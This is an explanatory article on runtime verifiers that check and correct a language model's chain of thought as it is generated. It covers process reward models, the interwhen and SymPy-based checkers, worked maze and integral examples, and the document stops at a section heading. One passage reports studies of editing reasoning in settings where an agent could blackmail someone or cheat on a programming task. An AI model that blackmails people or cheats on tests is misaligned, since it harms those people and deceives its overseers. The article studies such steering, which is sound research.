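# Runtime verifiers: checking and correcting a model's reasoning while it is being generated

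## What a runtime verifier does, and how it differs from scoring finished answers

A runtime verifier is a program or model that checks a language model's reasoning as it is being written and can change how it continues. It is one of a family of methods that use extra computation when a model answers a question rather than when its developers train it. Most other methods in that family act only on a finished answer, which they accept, reject or rank against others. The direct evidence on runtime verifiers dates mostly from 2025 and 2026 and comes from mathematics, puzzles, code and software agents that use tools.

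Runtime verifiers check the output of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A rollout is one complete run on one problem, from prompt to answer. Language models produce text in small units called tokens. Each token depends on everything before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for all that follows. Verifiers usually work on pieces larger than a token. The stretch of reasoning a verifier checks at one time is called a step, and it is often a paragraph.

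### From ranking answers to checking steps

Trained checkers for mathematical reasoning initially judged whole solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school problems, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. On a new problem, they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the second model scored highest. This improved performance about as much as using a model thirty times larger would have. The second model is now called an outcome reward model, which is a model trained to score finished answers. Sampling N finished answers and keeping the one with the highest score is called best-of-N.

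This method had two weaknesses. Because the labels came from final answers, a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as correct. And with the smaller of the two models tested, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell, probably because a large enough set of solutions will include some wrong ones that the verifier scores too highly. The verifier also produced a score after every token, so the scores needed to check a solution in progress already existed in 2021. Cobbe and colleagues ranked only complete solutions, and used the per-token scores in training to make the verifier better at judging them.

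The other common way to use a checker on finished work is generate-and-test. The model finishes an answer, the checker examines it, and if the answer fails, the model tries again, often with the checker's feedback added to the prompt. Both procedures are post-hoc scoring, since the checker scores the answer after the rollout has ended.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used labels for the individual steps of a solution. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions, and every step from that point on counted as wrong. A model trained on such labels to score each step is called a process reward model (PRM). An outcome reward model is trained on final answers instead. When the two kinds of model picked among 96 finished solutions, their error rates on final answers were nearly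 the same, at 14.1% for the PRM and 14.8% for the outcome reward model. The reasoning differed more. Among correctly answered problems, models trained by reinforcement learning on final-answer correctness made a mistake in the working 12.4% of the time at best, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. Surprisingly, even the reward models trained on final answers agreed more closely with the step labels than with the answer labels, so the two kinds are less distinct than their names suggest.

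Step labels became plentiful in 2023, when Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human judgements of single steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits that work with showing that step-level supervision can improve reasoning. It also notes that step rewards are harder to collect than outcome rewards, and easier for a model to exploit if their designers specify them badly.

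Scoring each step also lets a system do stepwise search, choosing among several candidate steps before the solution is complete. The usual method is beam search, in which the system keeps a few partial solutions, extends each with several possible next steps, scores the results and drops all but the best. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes lookahead search, a variant that uses more compute because it generates a few steps beyond each candidate before scoring it. With no lookahead steps, it is the same as ordinary beam search.

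Checking a single rollout as it runs is a separate line of research with less prior work. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) traces it back to tools for formal languages. PICARD (2021) rejected inadmissible tokens while a model wrote database queries. This works because a program can check a partial query against the query language's grammar, whereas ordinary reasoning in prose has no such grammar. Later systems handle free-form text. Streaming-VR (2025) uses a second language model to verify and refine new text during generation, and interwhen (2026) extracts checkable facts from the chain of thought and passes them to code.

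### Observe, judge, act

A runtime verifier repeatedly observes new text, judges whether the latest step is sound, and then either intervenes or lets the model continue. In the system that Elimelech and colleagues built for symbolic mathematics, for example, a small program scans the text for completed equations as the model writes. It passes each one to a computer algebra system, which compares the two sides numerically. If they agree, generation continues unchanged. If they disagree, the program halts generation, deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line, and adds a short note phrased as if the model were continuing its own reasoning. One such note begins "Wait, the line above is not correct" and gives the value of each side, −0.193147 and 0.140186. The model then resumes writing after the note.

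The verdict that a step is wrong is called a flag, the deletion is called a rollback, and the note is called a corrective message. In this design, the message doesn't include the correct derivation or a new strategy, so the model has to fix the error itself. Success therefore depends on both how well the checker finds errors and how well the model fixes them once it has the message.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines the judging part exactly. Its step verifier is a function h(x, τ₁, …, τₗ) that takes a problem x and the steps so far. It returns "yes" if the last step validly follows from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those earlier steps are correct. If an earlier step was faulty, the function may return anything, so it can locate the first error but cannot be relied on to judge the steps after it. It also does not check whether the steps make progress,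 so a chain of valid but pointless steps passes.

A runtime verifier can miss an error or raise a false alarm by flagging a correct step. Balcan and colleagues consider missed errors more dangerous because the system builds on them, while a false alarm often only leads to another attempt, though an interruption can also derail good reasoning.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) allows a third verdict, "unknown", for partial reasoning that does not yet contain the information needed to check a rule. The model then continues without interruption. If five corrections do not produce reasoning that passes, the system returns no solution.

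### A fragment against the whole argument

If a forty-paragraph solution fails, a score on the finished answer does not show which paragraph went wrong. A process reward model applied afterwards can locate the mistake, but by then the model has already used compute to generate all the text that followed it. The delay matters more for agents. An agent that writes to a database or cancels an order may do something irreversible, and a low score afterwards is little help. Bhat and colleagues usually run their checks alongside generation, but they hold back such write operations until the verifier has finished checking them.

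Scoring a finished answer has the advantage of covering the whole solution, including any corrections the model makes to its own mistakes. Reasoning models often make a mistake, notice it some paragraphs later and correct it. Most PRMs handle these recoveries badly because they learned from data in which every step after the first error counts as wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) tested three public PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was sound, and in the other the model had made an error and then corrected it. The three PRMs accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the first set as correct, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of the second.

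Solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer are common enough to affect results. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that they make up 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with human step labels. Outcome reward models judged those cases better than PRMs did. To test whether the outcome models had memorised the answers, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final step. The outcome models' performance dropped sharply, so they had been using the reasoning.

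Longer solutions are harder for step scorers because each extra step is another chance to misjudge something. Lee and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how step errors vary and correlate, that a PRM's expected squared log-error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's stays below a fixed bound. On mathematics with clean human labels, the PRM still beat the outcome model of the same simple classifier type. Across 14 subjects, where another language model had written the step labels, that advantage disappeared, and the best results came from an outcome model that writes out its own critique before giving a verdict.

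These tests used PRMs to judge finished solutions, and their results apply only partly to runtime use. A runtime verifier has the same weakness, because it cannot detect that the model was about to correct itself. But a scorer that penalizes an early mistake rejects a correct solution, while a runtime verifier that flags the same mistake interrupts the model, which then continues and may make the correction it would have made anyway.

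A verifier is more severely limited when it has access to only part of the text. The algebra checker of Elimelech and colleagues tests each equation without using the problem statement, so it can pass a correct calculation that answers the wrong question. It can miss misreadings and bad strategies for the same reason. A verifier that uses the problem and all earlier steps can catch more of these errors, but it must still evaluate a plan before its outcome is known.

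Stepwise search falls between the two. It catches problems early and doesn't require the model to be able to repair them, because it takes a different step instead. Balcan and colleagues show that, in theory, even if a generator has only a small chance of producing a correct next step, filtering repeated attempts with a good enough verifier can exponentially raise the chance of a fully correct solution. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model using beam search with a PRM roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter model on three mathematics datasets.

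Search writes several versions of each step and discards most of them, and the model continues from the surviving version without an explanation of what was wrong with the others. Selecting earlier is also not always better. In early experiments by Uesato and colleagues, choosing after every step instead of at the end raised final-answer error by one to two percentage points. Search also depends heavily on its scorer. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-N as the simplest case of beam search, one level deep and N wide, and notes that when the scorer is imperfect, increasing N past some point lowers true accuracy, as in the earlier example where performance declined after 400 samples.

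Bhat and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison between runtime and post-hoc checking. They gave the same code-based checks to two systems built on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight reasoning model. One applied the checks only to finished answers and retried on failure. The other applied them during generation and could also retry. With up to four attempts, the answer-only system scored 88.8% on maze questions and the runtime system scored 97.9%. On questions about spatial maps the scores were 74.8% and 85.3%, and on code generation they were about 64% and 76.5%.

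Part of that gap has little to do with when the checking happens. On the maze and map questions, the answer-only system generated almost exactly as much text as a single plain rollout, and allowing four attempts gave the same accuracy as allowing two, so its final check can hardly ever have rejected anything. The questions are four-way multiple choice, and a bare letter probably gives a program very little to test. In the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, a program can check the finished equation completely. Both systems reached 99.5% on it, and the runtime version's advantage was that it used about a third less text. On this evidence, runtime checking adds the most accuracy where the finished answer doesn't show the work behind it.

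### A hypothetical twenty-step problem

Suppose, as an invented example, that a problem takes twenty steps and that the model has a 0.98 probability of getting each step correct if the earlier ones are correct. The probability that the whole solution is correct is the product of the step probabilities, 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the same product structure for a verifier's estimate that a solution is correct.

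*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that if the error rate is constant, a common simplification, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. Under this assumption, the first error in rollouts that fail within twenty steps falls near step ten on average, so about half the text of such a rollout comes after the first error.

Adding a runtime verifier that catches 70% of errors, and a model that repairs 60% of those caught, removes 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of errors, assuming no false alarms and no other way to recover. The effective error rate per step drops from 2% to 1.16%, and the chance of success over 20 steps becomes 0.9884²⁰, or about 79%. Alternatively, a perfect final scorer could choose between two complete rollouts. This fails only when both rollouts fail, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.33², or about 89%, with twice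 the generation compute.

| Method (hypothetical) | Success, 20 steps | Success, 100 steps | Text generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One plain rollout | 67% | 13% | 1× |
| One rollout with runtime verifier | 79% | 31% | somewhat over 1× |
| Two rollouts, perfect final scorer | 89% | 25% | 2× |

At twenty steps, the second rollout wins if a perfect scorer chooses between the two, but that is a generous assumption. A scorer that picks the right rollout 78% of the time when exactly one is right only matches the runtime verifier's overall accuracy of 79%. Past roughly 65 steps, the runtime verifier beats even a perfect scorer, because both rollouts are likely to contain a mistake somewhere, while local repair can still fix mistakes as they occur.

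The repair rate matters as much as the catch rate. With the same checker, which catches 70% of errors, the system could discard a flagged step and sample a new one instead of sending a corrective message. If the new step is right 98% of the time, like any other, the success rate over twenty steps rises to 88%.

It also matters whether the verifier gets another chance to catch an error it missed. In the example, it gets one chance at each error. Bhat and colleagues analyse a model in which the verifier re-examines the state of the reasoning at every step, with a new chance to catch any remaining error. With the same 70% and 60%, that model gives about 95%. Real checkers probably fall well below that, because the reason a check missed an error often still applies at the next step. The benefits of the resampled step and the second rollout similarly depend on a new attempt failing independently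 of the old one, but a model that has misread the problem will tend to misread it again.

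## Reading the reasoning as it is written, interrupting it and resuming

A reasoning model's text arrives a few tokens at a time, with no reliable sign of where one step ends. The designer of a runtime verifier must choose where to divide the text, how to convert it into something a checker can evaluate, and whether the model keeps writing during the check. These choices determine how long an error goes undetected and how much text the system then discards.

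### Where to cut the stream

Paragraph breaks are the simplest places to split the reasoning, because a program can find them without interpreting the text. Phrases such as "But wait" also work as markers, since reasoning models tend to write them when they reconsider something. In agents, the clearest marker is a tool call, a structured request to run a program or to look up or change a record.

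interwhen, the system that Bhat and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, supports all of these. On puzzles it runs a check after every 40 paragraph breaks, and in agents it checks tool calls and their results. Each check covers all the reasoning so far, not just the latest forty paragraphs. Reasoning about puzzles is full of guesses and reversals, which makes it hard to pick out self-contained steps.

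Long intervals between checks save work but delay the detection of errors. If errors fall evenly between checks, an error is on average twenty paragraphs old when the next check begins, and the model may have built on it by then. Elimelech and colleagues' algebra checker instead tests each equation as soon as it is complete. When a check fails, the model has usually written only a few more words, and rollbacks discarded between 1.4 and 15.6 tokens on average, depending on the model. Such frequent checks are practical because finding and testing an equation takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

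Where to interrupt also depends on access to the model. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) could run the main tests in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* only on open-weight models, because closed models' APIs do not let outsiders intervene during reasoning. Tool calls are still visible in closed models, and Bhat and colleagues ran their agent checks on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini as well as on open models. For anyone using a closed model, the tool call may be the only practical place to interrupt.

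### Getting something checkable out of free text

Pattern matching is enough for equations. Elimelech and colleagues' program splits a chain such as a = b = c into the claims a = b and b = c. It also has to drop equations that don't assert anything. "x = θ/A" may just define x, and "x² + 2x + 1 = 0" is a condition to solve, which is false for most values of x. The program skips equations with a bare symbol on one side and equations whose two sides contain different variables. These rules of thumb also remove some genuine claims, so the program misses any errors in them.

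Most reasoning has no such notation. A model working through a maze may describe a move in half a sentence, take it back, and return to it two paragraphs later. In an earlier version of interwhen, Bhat and colleagues prompted the model to write its reasoning in a fixed format that a program could parse. They dropped this requirement in the later version because they thought a fixed format could restrict how the model approaches the problem.

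It uses a fork instead. The system copies the prompt and all the reasoning so far, adds a request for the current state of the work, and lets the copy write a short reply. A program parses the reply and passes it to the checker. The main run never receives the request, so the question cannot disturb it. How much the fork writes depends on the puzzle:

| Task | What the fork writes | Approximate length |
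| --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | The arithmetic expression found so far | 20 tokens |
| Maze | Start, exit, and every move and turn so far | 300 tokens |
| Logic grid puzzle | Which features belong to which house | 500 tokens |
| Spatial map | Every direction worked out between two places | 800 tokens |

This extraction was quite reliable. Among about 12,000 states that forks reported on mazes, Bhat and colleagues found 5 that were wrong and 15 with a missing value, which leads only to the verdict "unknown". For agents, a program reads the tool's name and arguments directly from the call, and it made no errors in 14,587 calls. Some values, such as a customer's account number, may appear only in the user's messages. A small 3-billion-parameter model extracted 398 of these without a mistake, and replacing it with GPT-5.4 changed the agents' success rates by at most 0.4 percentage points.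 Mazes and tool calls have a regular structure, though, and Bhat and colleagues don't expect extraction to be error-free everywhere.

A fork can also produce a claim that the model had not made. In the Game of 24, the fork cuts the reasoning short and gives the copy the start of a sentence to complete, "The expression that I found till now is". If the model has not found an expression yet, the copy still has to write something. The checker will probably reject this expression, and the model receives a correction for something that never appeared in the main run. The prompt for logic puzzles reduces this risk by asking only for assignments that the model is sure of.

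### Waiting for the check or writing on

Both interwhen and the algebra checker let the model keep writing during each check, and discard what it wrote in the meantime if the check fails. A run without errors therefore takes no longer than it would without a verifier, whereas pausing the model would make every check delay the answer. Elimelech and colleagues compare this to speculative execution, in which a processor runs the branch of a program it predicts will be needed and discards the results if the prediction was wrong.

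The longer a check takes, the more tokens the main run writes in the meantime, and these are wasted if the check fails. If a fork and the main run write at the same speed, the main run adds about 300 tokens during a 300-token maze fork, before the checker starts. Forks also run on the same graphics processors as the model, whereas the algebra checker doesn't need any.

Write operations have to wait for the check, but read-only calls can go ahead while it runs, since an unnecessary lookup does no harm. Suppose an agent's written task rules require the refund for a cancelled order to go to the original payment source. When the agent issues a cancellation call, interwhen reads the order number and refund target from the call, finds the payment source in the earlier text, and compares the two. If they differ, the call never runs, and the agent receives a message such as "Refund to credit card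 not allowed" (an example from Bhat and colleagues).

### One maze problem, start to finish

The maze below is invented and far smaller than a real test item, but the procedure and the wording of the messages come from Bhat and colleagues. S is the start, E is the exit, # is a wall and a dot is an open cell. The question is how many right turns the route from S to E contains.

```
S # # #
. # # #
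. . . #
# # . E
```

The only route goes down twice, right twice, down once and right once. Whether a turn is left or right depends on the direction of travel, so someone walking down the page who then heads for its right edge has turned left. Suppose the model overlooks this and counts the third move as a right turn.

At the fortieth paragraph break, the model has traced four moves. The system forks the run and prompts the fork to list the steps in a fixed format. For the third move, the fork lists the cells (2,0) and (2,1), a change of direction from down to right, and a running count of one right turn and no left turns. Meanwhile, the main run continues to the exit and counts the last move as a right turn too, for the same reason.

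The checker is a short program that stores the grid. It confirms that every move leads to an open neighbouring cell, then finds that the turn at the third move was to the left. The system halts the main run and deletes everything written since the fork, including the last two moves. It then adds a message that begins "Wait, I made an error at Step 3", describes the mistake, and ends with a sentence about retracing the path more carefully, and the model resumes from there. The model's original statement about the third move stays in the text because it came before the fork.

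At the next check, the fork lists the whole route with one right turn and two left turns. Every step passes and the route reaches the exit, so the system ends the reasoning itself. It inserts a message with the verified counts, closes the chain of thought and has the model give its final answer. Interwhen ends the reasoning early in the same way on the Game of 24, which probably explains why it produced less text there than a plain rollout did.

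Most interrupted runs stayed well short of interwhen's limit of five corrections. In the maze experiments, 281 runs received at least one correction, 78 at least two and 24 all five. Beyond the limit, interwhen returns no solution, whereas the model used by Elimelech and colleagues, which is limited to three rollbacks, continues to an answer without further corrections. Returning no solution makes sense where a wrong answer is worse than none. It would make less sense for the algebra checker, which tests isolated equations and can't detect whether the solution as a whole has failed.

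### Stopping, resampling and editing

Besides sending a corrective message, the system can respond to a flag by stopping the run, rolling back and sampling a new continuation without comment, changing a phrase in the text, or handing the step to a stronger model.

Models do not always stop reasoning when interrupted. Wu and colleagues cut off the reasoning of open-weight models at different points and made them answer. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning completed. But on hard mathematics and programming problems, models interrupted early often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its normal length. In programming tasks, they did this in the code comments. When the researchers only asked the models to hurry, some abandoned their reasoning within a few tokens, and accuracy on the harder tasks fell by up to 30%.

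Stopping works better when there is evidence that the answer is ready. Even without a checker, interwhen can end the reasoning once the same answer comes up several times in a row. With Qwen3-30B, stopping after two matching answers cut the text on mazes by 32% without changing accuracy. With Phi-4-reasoning, the best setting that preserved accuracy saved only about 5%. Bhat and colleagues picked the number of repetitions for each model and task after seeing the results, so a new user would have to tune that number.

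Resampling gives the model another attempt but no new information, and experiments on editing chains of thought suggest that the new attempt often goes the same way as the old one. Researchers tried three kinds of edit on three models, including DeepSeek R1, in five settings that concern behaviour rather than correctness. In one setting, an agent could blackmail someone, and in another, a model could cheat on a programming task. The first two kinds of edit were triggered by telltale phrases. Resampling deleted the phrase and regenerated the text, up to ten times, until the phrase no longer appeared. Substitution replaced the phrase with a fixed sentence to the opposite effect. Random insertion added the fixed sentence at arbitrary places, regardless of the phrases, about once per tenth of the chain of thought.

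Resampling was ineffective in all five settings. The models usually avoided the phrase within an attempt or two but went on to do the same thing, apparently because the new text expressed the same intention in different words. Random insertion generally worked best, and substitution was competitive only on the cheating task. In one setting, all three methods failed at first because DeepSeek R1 refused harmful requests almost immediately, which left hardly any reasoning to edit. The edits had an effect there only when the researchers also changed the prompt.

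The timing of a verifier's interruption still matters when its message is specific. A general reminder makes sense almost anywhere in a chain of thought, but a message about one equation makes sense only after that equation. These results are more worrying for resampling, because a second attempt may well remove a slip in arithmetic but will probably repeat a mistaken plan in new wording.

Substitution also has a practical weakness, because a list of phrases misses other wordings of the same idea. The researchers examined 30 failures in the harmful-request setting. In 83% of them, the list missed the model's wording; for example, the model wrote "I should decline" when the list contained "I should refuse". In the other 17%, the edit changed the reasoning as intended, but the final answer did not follow it.

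### Wording the message

A model may also ignore a message. Wu and colleagues altered a detail in mathematics and programming problems, let the models start reasoning, and then inserted an update that corrected the detail. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and it fell most when the update came late. Many models treated the update as doubtful, returned to the problem as first given and continued as before. When the update came 30% of the way through the reasoning, a classifier based on GPT-5 attributed roughly 80% of the errors to this behaviour.

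Wu and colleagues added a few sentences in the model's voice, saying that it had verified the update and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the loss on two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. A paraphrase worked equally well, so the exact words don't seem to matter. Placing the update inside the chain of thought worked slightly better than presenting it as a new message from the user. Continuing after the update usually took less text than starting again.

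These findings favour the first-person "Wait" messages that both the maze and algebra systems use. On programming tasks, however, interwhen ends the model's turn and presents the compiler's error as a message from the user, together with the earlier failed attempts. Models may also accept an error report more readily than a changed problem. A model told that two sides of an equation differ can recompute them, but it cannot confirm that a user really changed the question.

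A firm message is appropriate if the checker's flags are nearly always right. When false alarms are common, Bhat and colleagues suggest milder wording, such as "consider this suggestion if appropriate", so that the model is less likely to abandon correct work.

### Keeping or deleting the faulty text

Both systems leave the error in the chain of thought. Elimelech and colleagues deliberately keep the wrong line so that the message can refer to it. interwhen rolls back only to the fork, so the error and anything the model built on it before that point remain.

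This carries a risk, because models are easily influenced by what is already in their reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on four types of bad reasoning: empty rambling, work on an unrelated question, work on a slightly altered question, and an incorrect solution to the right question. When asked to judge these passages, the models recognised most types as unhelpful but were poor at spotting incorrect solutions. When the same passages appeared in their own chain of thought, the models tended to continue from them. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at abandoning a short irrelevant passage.

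Yang and colleagues then appended the words "But wait, let me think again". This helped considerably with incorrect solutions and with complete solutions to an altered question, but the models remained far less accurate than when they solved the problem from scratch. It helped little with the other passages.

A bare "wait" is therefore a weak correction after a long faulty passage. The algebra checker is better placed because only one wrong line precedes its message, which identifies the error. interwhen's messages are just as specific, but as many as forty paragraphs of misguided work may precede them. Rolling back to a point before the error would avoid this, but the system would have to locate the error in the main text, and a fork's list of moves does not show where the model first made each one. The system could instead return to the previous fork that passed, but this would discard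 some good work.

### Continuing from reasoning the model did not write

After any insertion, the model has to continue from text that it only partly wrote. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) measured how well 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters do this.

In their recoverability test, Li and Goyal take a problem that the model can solve, keep the first part of its reasoning, splice in the opening fifth of its reasoning on a different problem, and let it continue. A model that follows the spliced text will answer the wrong question. On mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved in every one of eight attempts, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. On programming problems, they did so 59.1% of the time.

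Skill at ordinary problems did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average score on the mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model with a benchmark average of 59.9%, recovered 98.4% of the time. Anyone choosing a model to run under a verifier therefore has to test how it handles interruptions rather than rely on its published scores.

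Distraction did the most damage when it was spliced in at the start of the reasoning, although models rarely do much there beyond restating the problem. When Li and Goyal preserved that first paragraph, the average recovery rate rose above 83.5% for every model except AM-Thinking-32B and one other. A rollback should therefore keep the model's restatement of the problem, unless the restatement is itself the error. The splice's position may also explain part of the poor recovery that Yang and colleagues saw, since their inserted passages read like the opening of a chain of thought.

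Training also affects recovery. Li and Goyal trained small models on solutions from AM-Thinking-32B and from two models that recover better. The models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions did about as well as the others on ordinary problems but recovered less often, even though all the training solutions were correct. Further training by reinforcement learning removed this difference. Li and Goyal suspect that reinforcement learning helped because it exposes a model to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering.

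The recoverability test is harsher in one respect than a runtime verifier would be, because the spliced text is long and carries no warning, while a corrective message is short and explicitly flags a problem. The test shows how far misleading text can throw off a model's reasoning, but not how often the model would repair an error after a clear message.

Li and Goyal's guidability test is relevant to handing a step to a stronger model, which is mainly a way to save compute. The test uses problems that a model solves at most once in eight attempts. A stronger model writes the first 20% to 80% of a solution, and the weaker model must finish it. For mathematics, Li and Goyal tested ten models, leaving out the five best because too few problems were hard enough for them. On the problems that all ten found hard, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. Each model did better on its own list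 of hard problems, with an average success rate of 26.7%, but 18.6% of the partial solutions on those lists already contained the correct answer. Sometimes a model rejected a correct answer in the partial solution and continued in a wrong direction. Scores on programming were higher, up to 47.3%, but most of the partial solutions there also gave away the answer.

The weaker model could barely solve these problems. It may do much better when a stronger model corrects a single mistake in a solution it could otherwise complete. When the weaker model cannot solve a problem at all, the stronger one should probably write the rest of the solution too.

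## Checking steps with code, algebra systems and solvers

A corrective message helps only if the verifier was right to flag an error. The most dependable flags come from deterministic checkers, which are programs that return the same verdict for the same input and don't rely on a language model's judgement. These programs can check only claims with an exact meaning, such as whether two expressions are equal or whether a refund goes to the card used to pay for the order. They can't test whether a calculation is worth doing or detect a breach of an unwritten rule.

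Bhat and colleagues call checkers sound if their verdicts match the rules they encode on every input, and complete if every rule has a checker. An unsound checker may interrupt correct work, while an incomplete set lets some errors through, which is often tolerable. They prove that adding a checker that never raises a false alarm cannot lower the chance of a compliant result, however many violations it misses. The proof uses a simplified model in which a rollout either complies with the rules or doesn't at each step. It assumes that the language model repairs a violation at least as often after a checker's message as it would unaided, and that a compliant rollout is more likely to stay compliant than a faulty one is to recover. But the less complete the checkers are, the less certain it is that a rollout without flags complies with the rules.

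### Testing an equation with numbers

The algebra checker of Elimelech and colleagues uses SymPy, an open-source computer algebra system. The obvious way to test an equation with such a system is to subtract one side from the other and simplify the difference to zero, but the simplification can fail even when the equation is true. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025), a benchmark of symbolic mathematics problems, makes some problems harder by inserting complicated expressions that equal 1. SymPy could not recognise two of the five hardest types of expression as equal to 1.

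Comparing numbers is easier than comparing formulas. The correct answer to one ASyMOB problem is ½√x, and Mathematica, another algebra system, returns it as e^(½(ln x − 2 ln 2)). The two look unrelated, but at x = 9 both equal 1.5. ASyMOB's grading program substitutes random numbers for the variables five times and accepts two expressions as equal if they differ by less than 0.002% each time. Elimelech and colleagues use the same procedure to check steps. If an equation has no variables, the program compares the two values directly.

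A check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time and returns one of four verdicts: holds, fails, not evaluable or timeout. Only "fails" triggers an interruption, so an equation SymPy can't handle goes unchecked. "Holds" means the two sides agreed at the sampled points, which is strong evidence but not a proof.

One ASyMOB problem asks for the integral of eˣ(x − 1) / (x(x + eˣ)) from 1 to 2. A good first step is to split the fraction into two parts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gets a sign wrong and writes:

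eˣ(x − 1) / (x(x + eˣ)) = (1 + eˣ) / (x + eˣ) + 1/x

Both sides contain the same variable and neither is a bare symbol, so the program's filters don't exclude the line as a definition or a condition. At x = 2, the left side is 0.393493 and the right side is 1.393493, so the check fails and the model receives a message with the two values. If the model changes the last plus to a minus, the sides agree, and integrating each part gives the correct answer, ln((2 + e²)/(2 + 2e)), or about 0.233.

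Suppose instead that the model treats the curve as a straight line between its two ends, and states this step in prose. The function is 0 at x = 1. For the other end, the model writes e²(2 − 1) / (2(2 + e²)) = e² / (4 + 2e²). It then averages the two values, writing (0 + e² / (4 + 2e²)) / 2 = e² / (8 + 4e²). The checker passes both equations because they are true, but the final answer, about 0.197, is wrong.

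The program can also raise false alarms. Because it doesn't use the problem statement, it can reject an equation that holds only under the problem's assumptions. If a problem specifies that x is positive, √(4x²) = 2x is correct, but it fails at x = −3, where the left side is 6 and the right side is −6. Rounding could also cause false alarms. The value 0.6931 differs from ln 2 by about 0.007%, which is more than the tolerance, so a model that writes an equals sign between them might be interrupted.

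### Results on symbolic mathematics

Elimelech and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 2,700 easy-to-intermediate ASyMOB problems. Each model attempted every problem five times without the checker and five times with it, and could receive at most three corrections per attempt.

| Model | Correct without checker | Correct with checker | Problems solved in all five attempts, without and with | Answers interrupted |
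| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 796 and 958 | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 254 and 255 | 22% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 428 and 451 | 42% |

The checker removed about 15% of Qwen3-30B's wrong answers, but only 5% of Gemma's and 2% of Qwen3-4B's. Qwen3-4B's gain is barely larger than the reported uncertainty of ±0.5 points without the checker and ±1.0 with it. The improvement came from the answers the checker flagged.

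For Qwen3-30B, most of the gain came from problems it could already sometimes solve. Elimelech and colleagues grouped problems by how many of four attempts without the checker had succeeded, then measured the gain on the fifth attempt. Problems with one to three successes improved by more than eight percentage points and accounted for about 82% of the total gain. This pattern would be expected from a checker that only catches slips, because a model that never solves a problem probably lacks a workable method, which a message about one false equation doesn't provide.

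The checker found a false equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers that the models gave without it, depending on the model. The other wrong answers contained errors in prose, errors in equations it couldn't evaluate, or true equations used in a bad plan. It also interrupted 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 38% of that model's answers were wrong without it, so many of the interrupted solutions would have ended correctly anyway. In those cases, the flag was a false alarm, the error didn't affect the answer, or the model would have fixed it on its own.

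ASyMOB also suits the method because it has no word problems, which left the models little to misread, and its solutions are mostly equations. The gains would probably be smaller on problems where the hard part is setting up the equations.

It is less clear whether stronger models would benefit. Shalyt and colleagues found that letting models run code raised the overall ASyMOB score of the older GPT-4o from 16.8% to 35.3%, while the score of the stronger o4-mini fell slightly, from 78.1% to 76.1%. But a model has to decide when to use a code tool, whereas the runtime checker tests every equation it can parse. Of the three models tested with the checker, the strongest gained the most, perhaps because it was best able to use its messages, but a model that rarely makes algebra mistakes would have less to gain.

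### Solvers and compilers

Some claims can be checked only in combination with others, as in a logic puzzle. For these, interwhen uses z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. Suppose a question places the museum northeast of the library and the library northeast of the park, but the model concludes that the park is north of the museum. If y measures how far north a place is, the question requires y(museum) > y(library) > y(park), while the model's claim requires y(park) > y(museum). No values satisfy both, so interwhen flags the claim.

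This test finds contradictions but not unsupported guesses. If the question states only that the museum and the park are both north of the library, the claim that the museum is north of the park passes, and so does the opposite claim. z3 could apply a stricter test by combining the known facts with the negation of the claim. If no values satisfy that combination, the claim follows from the facts. But a verifier that flagged every claim that failed the stricter test would interrupt the model whenever it tried out an assumption, which is a normal way to solve such puzzles.

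For programming tasks in the language Lean, interwhen uses the Lean compiler as its checker. The compiler confirms that a program is well formed, but not that it solves the task. This limited check still raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 71.6% without any restarts, because the model made more errors in Lean's syntax than in the logic of the tasks.

### From a written rulebook to a checker

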